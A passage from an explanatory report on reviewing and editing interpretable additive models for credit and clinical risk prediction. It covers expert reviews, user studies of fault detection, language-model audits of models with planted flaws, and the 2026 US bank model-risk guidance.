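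Sudjianto and Zhang merged the groups into three and fitted a separate logistic regression to each. The AUC on test loans rose from 0.832 to 0.839, which suggests that most of the original groups were unnecessary. But elsewhere in the paper they report a test AUC of 0.843 for the first network, which would make the change a small loss. Either way, the simpler model was about as accurate. They imposed no monotonic constraint, so the model doesn't guarantee the expected directions they observed.

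| Group | Loans | Share that defaulted | Important features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle credit quality | 5,602 | 46% | Credit score, loan-to-value ratio |
| Low credit quality | 747 | 90% | Whether payments are overdue |
| High credit quality | 219 | 15% | Whether the loan predates the financial crisis |

In the high-quality group, loans made after the crisis performed better, which Sudjianto and Zhang attribute to stricter lending standards. If they are right, this feature resembles asthma in the pneumonia model because it reflects the effect of an earlier decision, and a lender that relaxed its standards could no longer rely on it. The group contains only about 32 defaults, so its coefficients are much less certain than those of the largest group.

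Another feature was how far ahead the model was predicting. For weak borrowers, risk fell the longer a loan went without defaulting, while for strong borrowers it rose. Sudjianto and Zhang say this fits credit theory. The pattern may well be real, but they don't report predicting it before they saw the results, so it is weaker evidence of a sound model than the credit-score curve is.

### What clinicians accepted and rejected

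*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) describes a physician's review of an additive model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The data covered 26,564 children and included seven measurements, such as temperature, and 83 keywords from the reason for their visit. The model's AUC was 0.865.

The physician expected risk to be high for children with either a fever or a very low temperature. The curve had that shape, but it also had a peak at 96°F, and there is no physiological reason for 96°F to be more dangerous than 95°F. Apart from a dip at 103 to 104°F, the curve was level between 100 and 104°F, which fever-reducing medicine could explain. The team suspected that the dip occurred because doctors had waited to see whether the medicine worked, so treatment for sepsis came too late to be counted in the model. The physician removed the peak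 and the dip from the curve, and the hospital planned to adapt the edited model for use.

The model predicted whether a child received treatment for sepsis, so all its curves reflect doctors' decisions as well as illness. Some of the team's explanations were also poorly supported. Predicted risk was lowest when children breathed about five times a minute less than the normal rate for their age. The team accepted this because healthy adults breathe at the low end of the official adult range, but that is weak evidence about children.

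Wang and colleagues describe individual edits, whereas Hegselmann and colleagues reviewed a whole model and counted their verdicts. The model was built to predict which patients leaving intensive care would return or die within three days, which happened after 5.7% of the 15,589 stays. The team accepted 52 of the model's 85 feature effects without reservation, kept 15 despite a problem, and removed 18.

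| Problem | Effects with the problem | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody could interpret it | 17 | 10 |
| It contradicted medical knowledge | 13 | 6 |
| It was an artifact of the data | 8 | 6 |
| It reflected unfair differences in care | 0 | 0 |

Some effects had more than one problem. More than half of the effects that contradicted medical knowledge stayed in the model under the removal rule described earlier. The team also kept the curve for age, which had an unexplained peak at 60.

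The most useful discovery concerned a test of how long blood takes to clot. One curve for this test assigned a lower risk to patients whose blood clotted very slowly. The team compared the distribution of results across years and noticed that the hospital had changed its measurement procedure in 2019. The old procedure had produced the pattern in heart-surgery patients, so the pattern would not hold for future patients. The team removed all five curves for the test.

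The review did not make the model noticeably less accurate. The model had an AUC of 0.681 with 80 single-feature curves, 0.646 with five pairs added, and 0.680 after the team removed the pairs and 13 of the curves. The apparent gain from the review, from 0.646 to 0.680, therefore came from dropping the pairs. On the measure the researchers considered most important, which focuses on the rare patients who return, removing the 13 curves lowered the score from 0.130 to 0.119, a change smaller than the variation between splits of the data. The researchers expected another team to agree with many of their verdicts only by chance, because most curves had some fault and they had no exact rule for how serious a fault had to be to justify removing a curve.

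Reviews with this much detail are rare. Hegselmann and colleagues cite a survey of 42 studies of explainable AI in health records. Nine used inherently interpretable models, and only three reported that experts had confirmed the results. *Explainability in action* compares the feature rankings of an EBM and other models with published risk factors on four healthcare datasets, but no clinicians took part. The clinicians in Digitale and colleagues' 2025 study rated groups of patients but didn't inspect an additive model's curves.

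### Data faults, past decisions and new knowledge

The table sorts the main surprises by their most likely cause and gives the evidence for it.

| Surprise | Likely cause | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Flat risk at normal heart rates | Data fault | No rates recorded in that range |
| Lower risk with slow clotting | Data fault | Change of procedure in 2019 |
| Lower risk with asthma | Past decisions | Known use of intensive care |
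| Lower risk with chest pain or lung disease | Past decisions | Similarity to asthma only |
| Lower risk at very high sodium or creatinine | Past decisions | More treatment at similar levels |
| Safer mortgages after the crisis | Past decisions | Stricter standards, not tested in the data |
| Higher risk of death from age 80 | Unknown | Present in three sets of records |

Data faults are the easiest to confirm, because someone can check the records or ask the people who made them. Such faults can also return after a review. For example, the lowest consciousness score may only mean that staff could not test the patient. According to *Monitoring fairness in machine learning models that predict patient mortality* (2024), some staff enter the lowest score for heavily sedated patients and others enter the highest. Intensive-care units have different practices and may change them without telling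 the model's developers, so a curve that was sound when experts approved it can become misleading.

None of these cases produced clear new knowledge about disease or how borrowers behave. Lengerich and colleagues' evidence on sodium and creatinine comes closest, but it concerns how doctors treat patients. It gives hospitals a reason to study whether to start treatment earlier.

These cases probably make expert review look more productive than it usually is. Researchers have little reason to publish a review that found nothing, and they can't report the faults they missed. Caruana and colleagues printed 28 of their model's 56 terms and discussed the more interesting ones. Caruana, who also co-wrote the round-number and sepsis studies, works for Microsoft Research, which develops the EBM, and Sudjianto and Zhang helped develop the toolkit they were demonstrating. Hegselmann and colleagues'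 count is more informative because it includes the curves with no problem, but it comes from one team, one hospital and one model. None of the studies followed later patients or borrowers to see whether the reviewed model led to better decisions.

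## Do reviewers notice when a model is wrong?

Published case reports describe the faults that reviewers found, so they can't show how many faults reviewers miss. To count those, researchers need tests in which they already know where the model is wrong.

### People who use the predictions

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 members of the public estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model. Some participants saw the model's coefficients, such as $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, while others saw only its predictions. The model used either two features or eight. All groups saw the same apartments and, with one exception, the same predictions, so differences between the groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

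In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then judged twelve more. Those who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were best at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who were given the eight-feature model as a black box followed its predictions, even though the model was more accurate than they were on ordinary apartments.

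The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, regardless of the number of bedrooms, and its price was far too high. People who could see the coefficients corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices a tenth as high, gave the same result.

The researchers suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. In the third experiment, 1,000 people priced every apartment before they learned that there was a model, and those who then saw the coefficients did no worse than the others. In the fourth, with 800 people, those who saw the coefficients again did worse, but there was no clear difference among participants who were warned that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. The fourth experiment is better evidence because the researchers assigned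 the warning at random, whereas the third differed from the first two in several ways.

In a pilot study, participants priced each apartment before seeing the model's prediction for it, but they had already seen its predictions for earlier apartments. Those with the clear two-feature model gave first estimates closer to the model's predictions, probably because they had learned how it priced bathrooms and floor area. Credit officers who have studied a model's curves may likewise find it hard to say what they would have expected without them, which is one reason to collect their written expectations before showing them the curves.

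All these participants were using a model to judge one apartment at a time, much as a loan officer judges one application. The researchers worked more like validators. They saw from the coefficients that the model would overprice apartments with too many bathrooms, and used this to design the test apartments. They say this would have been harder with a black box. The coefficients therefore helped the researchers look for a fault in the model, although they hindered the participants in pricing apartments.

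### Data scientists who examine a model

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested people with more training, 11 data scientists at a large technology company. Each worked with a model that used 1994 census data to predict who earned more than $50,000. Six had an additive model from InterpretML, with its curves, and five had a LightGBM model with plots of Shapley values. The researchers built six common problems into the task and asked a question about each. They counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as noticing the problem.

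| Problem | Participants who noticed (of 11) |
|---|---|
| Missing ages filled in with the average, 38 | 4 |
| One type of employer listed under three names | 1 |
| Education included twice, in different forms | 3 |
| Working hours divided into arbitrary ranges | 3 |
| Data from 1994 used for predictions today | 10 |
| Too few wrong predictions to show how to improve the model | 8 |

Participants noticed an average of 2.5 problems. General experience was enough to notice the problems in the last two rows of the table. The first four rows are faults in the data, and participants noticed only 11 of a possible 44, a quarter. They still rated their confidence that they understood the plots at 5.6 out of 7. For one of the data faults, the researchers had filled in the missing ages only for high earners, which produced a spike in predicted income at 38. One participant who saw the spike on the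 additive model's curve commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

The researchers then surveyed 197 data scientists and scrambled the feature names for about half of them, so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. People with the additive model read their plots more accurately and with less effort than people with Shapley plots. Among those who saw scrambled names, people with the additive model were also less confident that the model was reasonable. But scrambling did not significantly change how ready people thought the model was for use, and about two-thirds of all respondents leaned towards deploying it. Fewer than 2% could accurately explain what the score on a feature's curve measured.

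The survey's result in favour of additive models needs independent confirmation, because some of the researchers develop EBMs and the survey compared two different models as well as two kinds of plot. Any bias towards EBMs would not explain why users of both tools overlooked so much. Respondents with more machine-learning experience read the plots better and were less willing to deploy the model.

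Experience can cause other mistakes. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) watched 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists examine a model of Titanic survival using Shapley plots. The novices tended to treat the plots as the truth, while the experts started with their own hypotheses and used the plots selectively to check them. However, several experts blamed the Shapley method for oddities that came from the data or the model, and only two correctly distinguished these sources. A reviewer of an additive model can't blame an odd curve on the explanation method, because the curve is part of the model.

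Novices averaged 81% and experts 74% on ten questions about the model, but a gap that size could easily be due to chance in such small groups. The study planted no faults in the model, and none of its experts was over 30, so it provides little evidence about whether senior validators would notice a faulty model.

### Finding faults in an EBM's curves

Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, deliberately made an EBM with visible faults. They trained it to predict hourly bicycle rentals from a small part of the available data, which gave it some implausible curves, such as higher predicted demand in strong winds. They told 42 people with decision-making jobs that the model was imperfect and let them practise with feedback on 16 cases, including eight where the model was badly wrong.

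On new cases, participants' predictions were off by 99 bicycles on average, compared with 121 for the model. The researchers also asked them to choose, from six options, the range of a feature where the model was most wrong. They chose correctly 33% of the time, while guessing would have been correct 17% of the time. If they guessed whenever they didn't know, they knew about a fifth of the answers.

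Participants were therefore better at correcting the predictions than at finding the faults behind them. The study had no comparison group without the curves, so common sense about cycling or the practice feedback may explain much of their success. The half of participants who could ask a chat assistant about the model did no better than those who had a fixed set of questions and answers. The researchers describe these results as preliminary and plan a larger study.

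Seeing a model's curves doesn't necessarily make people trust it more, either. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) studied 280 people who made similar rental predictions. Showing people an additive model's curves did not significantly increase the share who chose to use it, but letting them adjust its predictions did.

### Language models as readers of curves

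In *LLMs Understand Glass-Box Models, Discover Surprises, and Suggest Repairs*, Lengerich, Bordt and colleagues (2023) used a language model, GPT-4, to review the curves of a pneumonia model. They wrote out each curve as a list of ranges and values, showed GPT-4 one list at a time, and asked it to point out anything surprising. GPT-4 then combined its notes into a summary of the whole model. This approach depends on the model's additive structure, which allows each curve to be read separately. Bordt and colleagues report that the complete model took 43,592 tokens (short pieces of text), more than GPT-4 could process at once, but the longest single curve took only 2,345.

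Bordt and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to read individual values from curves, and it got 64 of 75 right. It recognized 11 of 12 monotonic curves, which only rise or only fall, but it also mislabeled 9 of 50 other curves as monotonic. Most of those 9 were nearly monotonic. This matters in a review because GPT-4 was likely to make the same mistake with a curve like the invented lender's credit-line curve, which rises until it drops for the last 3% of borrowers.

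In the 2023 paper, the researchers also marked a wrong answer from GPT-4 as correct. GPT-4 said that an 82-year-old would have a 57% chance of dying from pneumonia. It had converted age's contribution of +0.29 directly into a probability and left out the baseline. About 11% of the patients died, so the risk for an otherwise average 82-year-old would be about 14%.

Neither paper measured what share of a model's faults GPT-4 could find, or how many false alarms it would raise.

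### A blinded audit without the curves

Zhiyu Liu and Xinyu Yang measured both in November 2026, using a much newer language model that was given only predictions. Their paper, *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, starts from the eight stroke models mentioned earlier. They made three copies of each and planted one flaw in every copy, which gave 24 altered copies and 32 models in total.

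| Flaw | What the researchers changed | Models in which the audit found it |
|---|---|---|
| Under-predicted group | Lowered the log-odds by 1.0 for patients with two or three characteristics, such as women with partial loss of vision | 8 of 8 |
| Reversed effect | Made an established risk factor, such as drowsiness, appear protective | 7 of 8 |
| Implausible step | Raised or lowered the log-odds by 1.0 above an arbitrary value, such as age 69 | 8 of 8 |

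These are large flaws. A drop of 1.0 in the log-odds turns a predicted risk of 50% into 27%.

GPT-6 Astra audited each model three times. It could make up patients, obtain the model's log-odds for them, and run calculations on the results. The researchers told it to report problems of the three kinds in the table but did not mention that anyone had planted flaws. They set the scoring rules before the first audit, and a program applied them. A typical audit took 16 minutes.

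The language model found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits (96%). The three audits of each model always agreed, so they count as only 24 separate tests, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 80% to 99%. All three misses were on the smallest reversal, which involved a disorder of spatial perception that raised the log-odds of death by only 0.29 in the original model.

Each audit also had to produce a formula that imitated the model. On average, these formulas accounted for 97.6% of the variation in the models' log-odds, compared with 95.9% for additive formulas of the kind an analyst might fit. The audits' formulas were also much longer, with a median of 128 terms against 42. They fitted the neural networks least well, with an average error of 0.27 in log-odds, enough to turn a risk of 50% into 57%. When the language model could also read the weights of two of the networks, its formulas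 hardly improved.

### False alarms and a simpler competitor

The audits produced 1,132 reports of problems, and the program could check 1,089 of them. Of those, 655 (60%) failed the check, though the researchers had expected no more than 10% to fail. Most of the failures (412) described a problem that was present but below the threshold of 0.25 log-odds, and nearly all of these were small steps in EBMs and boosted trees. Another 79 described behaviour that affected at least 5% of patients but not the average. The remaining 164, or 15% of all the reports checked, described something the researchers could not find in the model.

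The number of problems reported depended heavily on the kind of model. Audits listed an average of 1.5 problems for a logistic regression, 4.1 for a neural network, 19.0 for boosted trees and 22.5 for an EBM. When an audit found a planted flaw, it almost always listed it first, but the first problem listed was not necessarily serious. Of the 24 audits of models without planted flaws, 21 reported at least one problem, and in 11 of those the researchers' checks did not find the first problem listed. Some of those problems may exist only for the made-up patients that the language model tested.

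Liu and Yang also wrote an ordinary program to search for the same three kinds of flaw using only predictions. It found all 24, and none of its 45 reports failed the check. The program had an advantage because it had a list of established risk factors and used nearly the same measures as the check. But the language model's prompt had also named the kinds of problem, so the test doesn't show what either would find if nobody knew what to look for.

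The language model was much worse at finding new medical knowledge. It listed 601 unexpected relationships in the eight original models. The researchers tested these on patients who joined the stroke trial later and compared the results with those of a routine regression search through the training data. The last column covers only relationships that also passed a check on the training data.

| Source of the relationships | Number proposed | Held in later patients | Held, after a check on the training data |
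|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 601 | 11% | 33% |
| Regression search | 101 | 28% | 30% |
| Strongest interactions in the models | 348 | 10% | 23% |
| Random pairs of features | 348 | 6% | 12% |

The last column is the fairer comparison because the regression search proposed only its strongest candidates, and the two methods were about equal there. After the researchers removed duplicates, 19 of the language model's relationships had passed both tests, and the regression search had also found 16 of them. A surprising pattern in an accurate model is therefore more likely to be noise than a discovery, even when the description of the model is correct.

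### What readable models still add

The audit weakens one argument for readable models. In the pneumonia project, researchers rejected a neural network because it might contain dangerous patterns that nobody could see. A hospital with a vendor's model could now search for such patterns using only the model's predictions. It would still need someone to separate real problems from false alarms, but a program can check each suspected pattern by querying the model again.

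However, the planted flaws were larger than many faults that people have found by reading curves. Asthma lowered the predicted log-odds of death from pneumonia by about 0.22, less than the 0.29 in the reversed effect that the audit missed. The invented lender's unexplained drop is 0.32 and affects 3% of borrowers, whereas most planted flaws changed the predictions of at least 6% of patients. Nobody has asked experts to review the same 32 models by reading curves, so we don't know whether they would do better on small faults.

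A readable model also limits where a fault can be. An additive model with only single-feature curves can't make a special adjustment for women with partial loss of vision, because that would depend on two features at once. A reviewer who has looked at every curve has therefore seen everything the model can do. With a black box, an auditor can query only some of the possible combinations of features, and a fault may lie in one that nobody tried.

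## What can be done about an effect that looks wrong?

The fix depends on what caused the effect. For example, a lender's model might show predicted risk dropping for borrowers who use more than 95% of their credit limit. If the drop comes from cards with no recorded limit, the lender should correct the records. If these borrowers defaulted less because the lender had offered them lower instalments, the records are accurate and the model needs a different fix.

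| Response | What it changes | What it can break | How to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the data and refit | Possibly every curve | The live system may still supply the old values | Compare all the curves, and check live records |
| Redefine or drop the feature and refit | The model's inputs | Related features may absorb the effect | Look for changes in related curves |
| Constrain the curve and refit | The curve's direction, and possibly other curves | An unconstrained feature may undo the constraint | Compare predictions as well as curves |
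| Edit the fitted curve | One curve | Predictions for the people on that part of it | List everyone whose score changes |
| Restrict the model's use | Who gets a score, or for what purpose | Excluded people may get worse decisions | Follow their outcomes |
| Accept the effect with a written reason | Nothing | The reason may stop being true | Keep comparing predictions with outcomes |

A developer can redefine a feature by splitting it. If the drop comes from people who pay off a low-limit card every month, adding a feature for paying in full should shrink the drop. The lender could also restrict the model's use by sending applicants above 95% to a credit officer. Similarly, a hospital could use the pneumonia model to plan beds, which requires predictions under existing care, but not to decide whom to admit.

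If the lender accepts the drop because it will keep offering lower instalments, the written reason should include that condition. Otherwise, whoever ends the offer may not know that the credit model depends on the offer.

### Why dropping a feature can fail

When a developer drops a feature and refits the model, the model can rebuild much of that feature's effect from related features. Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2022) demonstrated this with simulated salaries in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition*. Men worked 40 hours a week on average and women 30. Everyone earned one unit per weekly hour, and men received another 20 units for being men.

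A boosted-tree model trained on sex and hours predicted a median gap of 29.79 between men and women. When the researchers dropped sex and refitted the model, the gap was still 29.79 because working hours were closely related to sex. Training on both features and then removing every term that involved sex reduced the gap to 10.57, close to the 10 units that the difference in hours explains. The benefit was smaller on real census data, where the gap was 0.13 in the full model, 0.07 after refitting and 0.05 after removing the terms.

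Refitting also made the fault harder to see. The refitted model has no effect for sex that a reviewer could inspect, and its effect for hours is too steep. A reviewer might accept that effect because people who work longer do earn more. Similarly, if a hospital dropped asthma from the pneumonia model but kept a feature for asthma medication, the model could still predict low risk for the same patients.

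*Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (2020) analyses models that rely on several misleading features. In one small example, removing one misleading feature raises the weight on another from 2/3 to 1. The model's errors then grow most for groups whose members vary most on a characteristic the model already handled incorrectly.

Keeping the feature during training and correcting its curve afterwards can be safer than removing the feature beforehand, because the feature's own curve can then capture the effect. In an additive model, changing that curve leaves the others unchanged. This works only if training has separated the features well. If the model divided the benefit of intensive care between asthma and asthma medication, setting the asthma effect to zero would remove only part of that benefit.

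The developer may have to treat closely related features as a group. Saveliev and colleagues refit their models without the whole group and measure how much each case's log loss rises. Hegselmann and colleagues likewise removed all five blood-clotting curves, not just the strangest-looking one.

### Constraining the curve or correcting it afterwards

Related features can also defeat a monotonic constraint. In *Monotone models*, a discussion on InterpretML's public development site, Garve asked for constraints that apply during EBM training. Caruana replied with an example where a dataset has two copies of a feature and the developer constrains only one. The effect learned for the constrained copy is monotonic, but the effect learned for the other copy undoes the constraint.

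Suppose the invented lender's data included both current and last month's use of credit lines, and the two were nearly identical. If the lender constrained only the curve for current use, that curve could stay level above 95% while the curve for last month's use fell by 0.32. Applicants would get the same scores as before, but a validator who checked only the constrained curve would think the problem was solved.

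For this reason, the documentation for InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor* generally recommends correcting the curve after training. The software uses isotonic regression, which finds the closest curve that never falls (or never rises), giving more weight to parts of the curve with more people. The lender's curve is at +0.82 for the 10% of borrowers who use 80–95% of their limit and at +0.50 for the 3% above that. Isotonic regression moves both groups to the weighted average:

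(10 × 0.82 + 3 × 0.50) / 13 = 0.75

For someone average on the other features, predicted risk at values of this feature above 95% rises from 18% to 22%. At values of 80–95%, it falls from 24% to 22%, although nobody had questioned that part of the curve. A developer who wants to keep that part unchanged can raise only the last step, to +0.82.

The correction doesn't change the tables for pairs of features, so InterpretML advises leaving out any pair that includes a feature whose effect must always go in the same direction. By default, the software chooses that direction from the data, so a developer who is enforcing an expert's expectation should set it explicitly.

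There is also a good case for constraining the model during training. Garve objected that correcting a model after training only alters what it has already learned. Salvadé and Hillel argue that training under the constraint finds the best model that obeys it, whereas reshaping a finished curve can lose accuracy if the violation was large. Caruana agreed that constraints in training are the best choice when every feature needs one, as some regulated lenders require. InterpretML's developers accept them when the modeller is certain of the effect's direction, as with a physical law.

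Monotonicity constraints usually reduce accuracy only slightly. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (Koklev, 2025) compared boosted trees with and without them on five public credit datasets. The constraints reduced AUC by at most about 2.9%, which would take a model from 0.80 to 0.777. The loss was typically below 0.2% on large datasets and highest on smaller ones with many constrained features. Koklev left features unconstrained when the evidence about the direction of their effect was mixed, so these figures don't measure how much accuracy is lost when experts insist on a rule that the data contradict.

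### Editing curves in GAM Changer

The physician who edited the sepsis model's temperature curve used GAM Changer, a free tool that Wang and colleagues built for editing additive models in a web browser. The user selects part of a curve and can drag it up or down, replace it with a straight line or a few equal steps, or make it only rise or only fall. The user can also flatten it to the height of either end, to its average, or to zero.

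After each edit, the tool recalculates accuracy, AUC and the number of wrong predictions. It can do this for everyone, for people on the selected part of the curve, or for a chosen group, such as women. It also compares the people on the selected part with the full training data and lists the features on which they differ most. The tool records each edit in a history, with its time and a description. The user can undo any edit and must confirm them all before saving the model.

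An edit to a small part of one curve barely changes overall accuracy, so figures for the people affected are also important. When the team removed the drop in predicted risk after age 100 from the pneumonia model, accuracy fell by only 0.0004, but the edit produced new false alarms for two of the 28 patients affected. The tool also showed that a disproportionate number of the 28 patients were women.

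| Model and curve | Edit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, age over 100 | Raised to the level of slightly younger patients | No strong evidence that they are safer |
| Pneumonia, age 81 to 87 | Straight line in place of a sudden rise | Patients just below the rise could miss care |
| Pneumonia, asthma | Set to zero | Faster care may explain the lower risk |
| Sepsis, very slow breathing | Removed a fall in risk | No physiological explanation |
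| Sepsis, fast breathing | Made risk never fall | Risk should only increase with the rate |
| Sepsis, very low blood pressure | Raised to +0.38 | A false alarm is safer than a missed case |

The physician considered replacing the curve for fast breathing with a straight line, but rejected this because it would have erased a flat section. Many children whose breathing rates are in that section have asthma or bronchiolitis and are unlikely to need sepsis treatment. Requiring that the curve never fall kept most of that information.

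Some edits reflected a judgment that missed cases are worse than false alarms. The lowest blood-pressure readings were probably measurement errors, but the physician still wanted the model to treat those children as high-risk. For the same reason, the team kept a sudden rise in predicted risk at very high pressures, although those readings were probably errors too. Wang and colleagues say they would have made different edits if false alarms had been the more serious mistake.

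Setting the asthma effect to zero gives patients with asthma an average contribution, which may still be too low if their risk without fast treatment is above average. A different kind of model might not have avoided such problems. *GAM Changer* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2021), an early account of the tool, reports that XGBoost and a random forest also predicted lower risk after age 100. The AUC was 0.850 for XGBoost and 0.845 for the random forest, against 0.853 for the additive model.

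### What data scientists did with a loan model

Wang and colleagues also watched seven data scientists, four of them in finance, use the tool for about an hour each on a LendingClub loan model. All seven had seen counterintuitive curves in their own work, and most already fixed them by changing the features. One said a legal compliance team decided which features to exclude. Another trained several models and chose one that was accurate and had the expected trends.

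The participants gave the tool the highest possible rating for enjoyment and an average of 6.14 out of 7 for ease of use. The researchers recruited them through InterpretML's own site, so they were probably more receptive than most. The study did not test whether the participants' edits improved the model.

Participants disagreed about whether to change one of the model's effects. The model predicted that people with almost no debt were less likely to repay than people whose debts were 3–8% of income, and one suggested task was to raise the low-debt group's score. Five participants thought the original pattern made sense, because people with little debt may have little experience of borrowing. Two of the five raised the score anyway. One wanted the effect to run in one direction and expected other features to account for inexperience, while the other didn't want to punish people for having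 no debt. A third was uncomfortable making the change without asking finance experts, and a fourth kept the pattern but smoothed some small bumps.

### Why a better model can score worse

Developers usually test a model on held-out records, but those records come from the same past as the training data. Suppose that the lender's offer of lower instalments caused the drop above 95%, and that the developer raises the last step of the curve to +0.82. For borrowers average on the other features, the original curve predicts an 18.2% default rate above 95% and the edited curve 23.5%. With the offer in place, 18.2% default. If the lender ends the offer, suppose the rate rises to 25%. These are the average log losses for borrowers above 95%, where lower is better:

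| | Offer in place | Offer ended |
|---|---|---|
| Original curve | 0.474 | 0.577 |
| Edited curve | 0.483 | 0.563 |

The original curve does better on the held-out records, but the edited one is better once the offer ends. Wang and colleagues therefore treat held-out accuracy as secondary to how an edited model performs in its intended use. They checked accuracy mainly to catch accidental damage, and for both medical models they ran the checks on samples of the training data.

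Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025), in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, show how treatment can lead researchers to choose the wrong model. They consider a trial that treats a random share of patients, where the aim is to predict what would happen without treatment. If researchers average the AUCs of the treated and untreated groups, the expected result is

measured AUC = (1 − α) × true AUC + α × 0.5 + β × C

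C is the covariance between a model's ranking of patients by risk and the treatment's effect on their risk. That effect is negative for patients whom treatment helps, so a model that ranks those patients as safe gets a higher C. α and β are the same for every model tested on the same data, and β is always positive. If the trial treats half the patients and 10% of those treated die, β is 0.5 / (0.1 × 0.9), or 5.6. Raising C by 0.002 then adds 0.011 to a model's measured AUC. A pneumonia model that rates patients with asthma as safe could get a higher measured AUC this way.

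### Evidence that could settle the matter

People could use this argument to excuse any edit that lowers accuracy, so whoever makes the edit needs other evidence that it helps. The easiest evidence to get comes from people who did not receive the intervention, such as borrowers who declined the lender's offer. But they may differ from those who accepted. Researchers can reweight the data to make the groups more alike if chance played some part in who got the intervention, but not if a strict rule determined it, such as making an offer to everyone above 95%.

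Pausing the intervention removes that problem, though Chen and colleagues note that an organisation may then have to find other work for the staff who deliver it. In a randomized trial, the untreated group gives an unbiased test. Suppose the lender withheld the offer from 300 randomly chosen borrowers above 95%, and 25% of them defaulted. The standard error would be 2.5 percentage points, small enough to show that the original 18.2% was too low. Chen and colleagues also developed a way to reweight the treated group so that it can be used as evidence too.

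A hospital can't withhold intensive care from patients with asthma to test a curve, but it may be able to use results from existing treatment trials. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) discusses models of heart-disease risk in which the developer fixes a treatment's effect at its value from trials. This usually makes predictions less accurate. For example, a model often learns an effect for blood-pressure drugs that has the opposite sign to their causal effect.

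The repair can also make the model count a treatment's benefit twice. If a patient starts taking the drugs and their blood pressure falls from 140 to 130, the model may lower the predicted risk once for the drugs and again for the lower pressure. Sperrin and colleagues address this by using an ordinary predictive model for the patient's first visit and a separate causal model for later changes. On records of 4 million people in Britain, the average gap between predicted and observed risk was 0.1 percentage points with this method, and 0.5 with a model that used only causal values for the risk factors that treatment can change.

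Even a correct prediction may not lead to a better decision. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) argues that the ideal test is an experiment comparing outcomes with and without the tool. The result can still be misleading, because the experiment's design can change how much decision-makers respond to the predictions.

### Edits that hide a preference

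One participant in the loan study warned that "Anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want". Wang and colleagues accept that their safeguards can't rule out harmful bias or deliberate manipulation. A lender could also conceal a disparity by flattening the curve for years at address, which reviewers might recognise as a proxy, while leaving much the same disparity in the other curves.

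Developers can also impose their preferences without editing a curve by hand, for example by training many models and keeping one with the expected curves. They may leave no record of the models they rejected. After a hand edit, a validator who has both versions of an additive model can subtract one score from the other to see exactly whom the edit affected and by how much. If the validator rejects the edit, the developer can restore the original curve.

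A log of edits is useful only if someone independent reads it. GAM Changer describes each edit automatically but relies on the user to explain the reason for it, so the organisation has to require one. Nobody independent approved the sepsis edits. A physician on the research team trained the model and edited it after discussing the changes with three colleagues. In a bank, a validator should approve such edits before use and check approval rates by group, since a flattened curve doesn't show that a disparity has gone.

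## What must the model's records and the reasons for a refusal contain?

When someone edits a curve or decides to leave a strange one alone, their organisation needs a record of what they decided and why, because they may have changed jobs by the time anyone questions the curve. US bank supervisors used to describe these records in some detail, but since April 2026 they have left most decisions about them to banks. The rules on what a lender must tell a refused applicant have changed much less.

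### The 2026 guidance for US banks

The Federal Reserve calls its revised guidance SR 26-2 and the 2011 guidance SR 11-7. It issued the new text on 17 April 2026 with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). The Federal Reserve expects the guidance to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets, though a smaller bank with many complex models may need it too. The guidance covers statistical models and conventional machine learning but excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks on their own) because both are new and changing quickly. The agencies plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC bulletin announcing the change.

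The agencies define a model as a complex method that applies statistical, economic or financial theory to data to produce estimates. They exclude simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no such theory behind them, but they don't say how complex a method has to be. A scorecard is easy to add up, but its points usually come from a regression, so a bank that assumed its scorecards were exempt would be taking a risk.

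The amount of checking depends on the model's inherent risk and its materiality. Inherent risk rises with the model's complexity and the number of assumptions it needs. Materiality means how much business depends on the model and what the bank uses it for. A bank may do little more than list an immaterial model and watch for changes. A model that decides most of a bank's loan applications is material even if it is simple.

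The guidance mentions interpretability once, in a passage on conceptual soundness, which means whether the model's design makes sense. The agencies say that examining the theory behind a model may be important in some cases, while interpretability measures or a comparison with other models may be more practical in others. Reviewing feature effects is therefore one way to assess conceptual soundness, but a bank with a black box can choose another, and the guidance doesn't require an interpretable model. At most, a bank could argue that a simpler model has less inherent risk and needs a lighter review.

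The agencies also state that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that they won't criticise a bank for not complying with it. They can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) similarly says that non-compliance "alone" will not lead to criticism.

Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two texts, describes a shift from detailed expectations to general principles. These are the changes that most affect the review of a credit model:

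| Subject | 2011 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banks most affected | Assets of $1 billion or more | Assets over $30 billion |
| Regular review | At least once a year | Depends on the model |
| Effective challenge | Incentives, competence and influence | Expertise, independence and standing |
| Validators' independence | Separation from developers, supported by pay and reporting lines | The rigour of the review matters more than the organisation chart |
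| Documentation | Enough for an outsider to understand the model | "Adequate", with few details |
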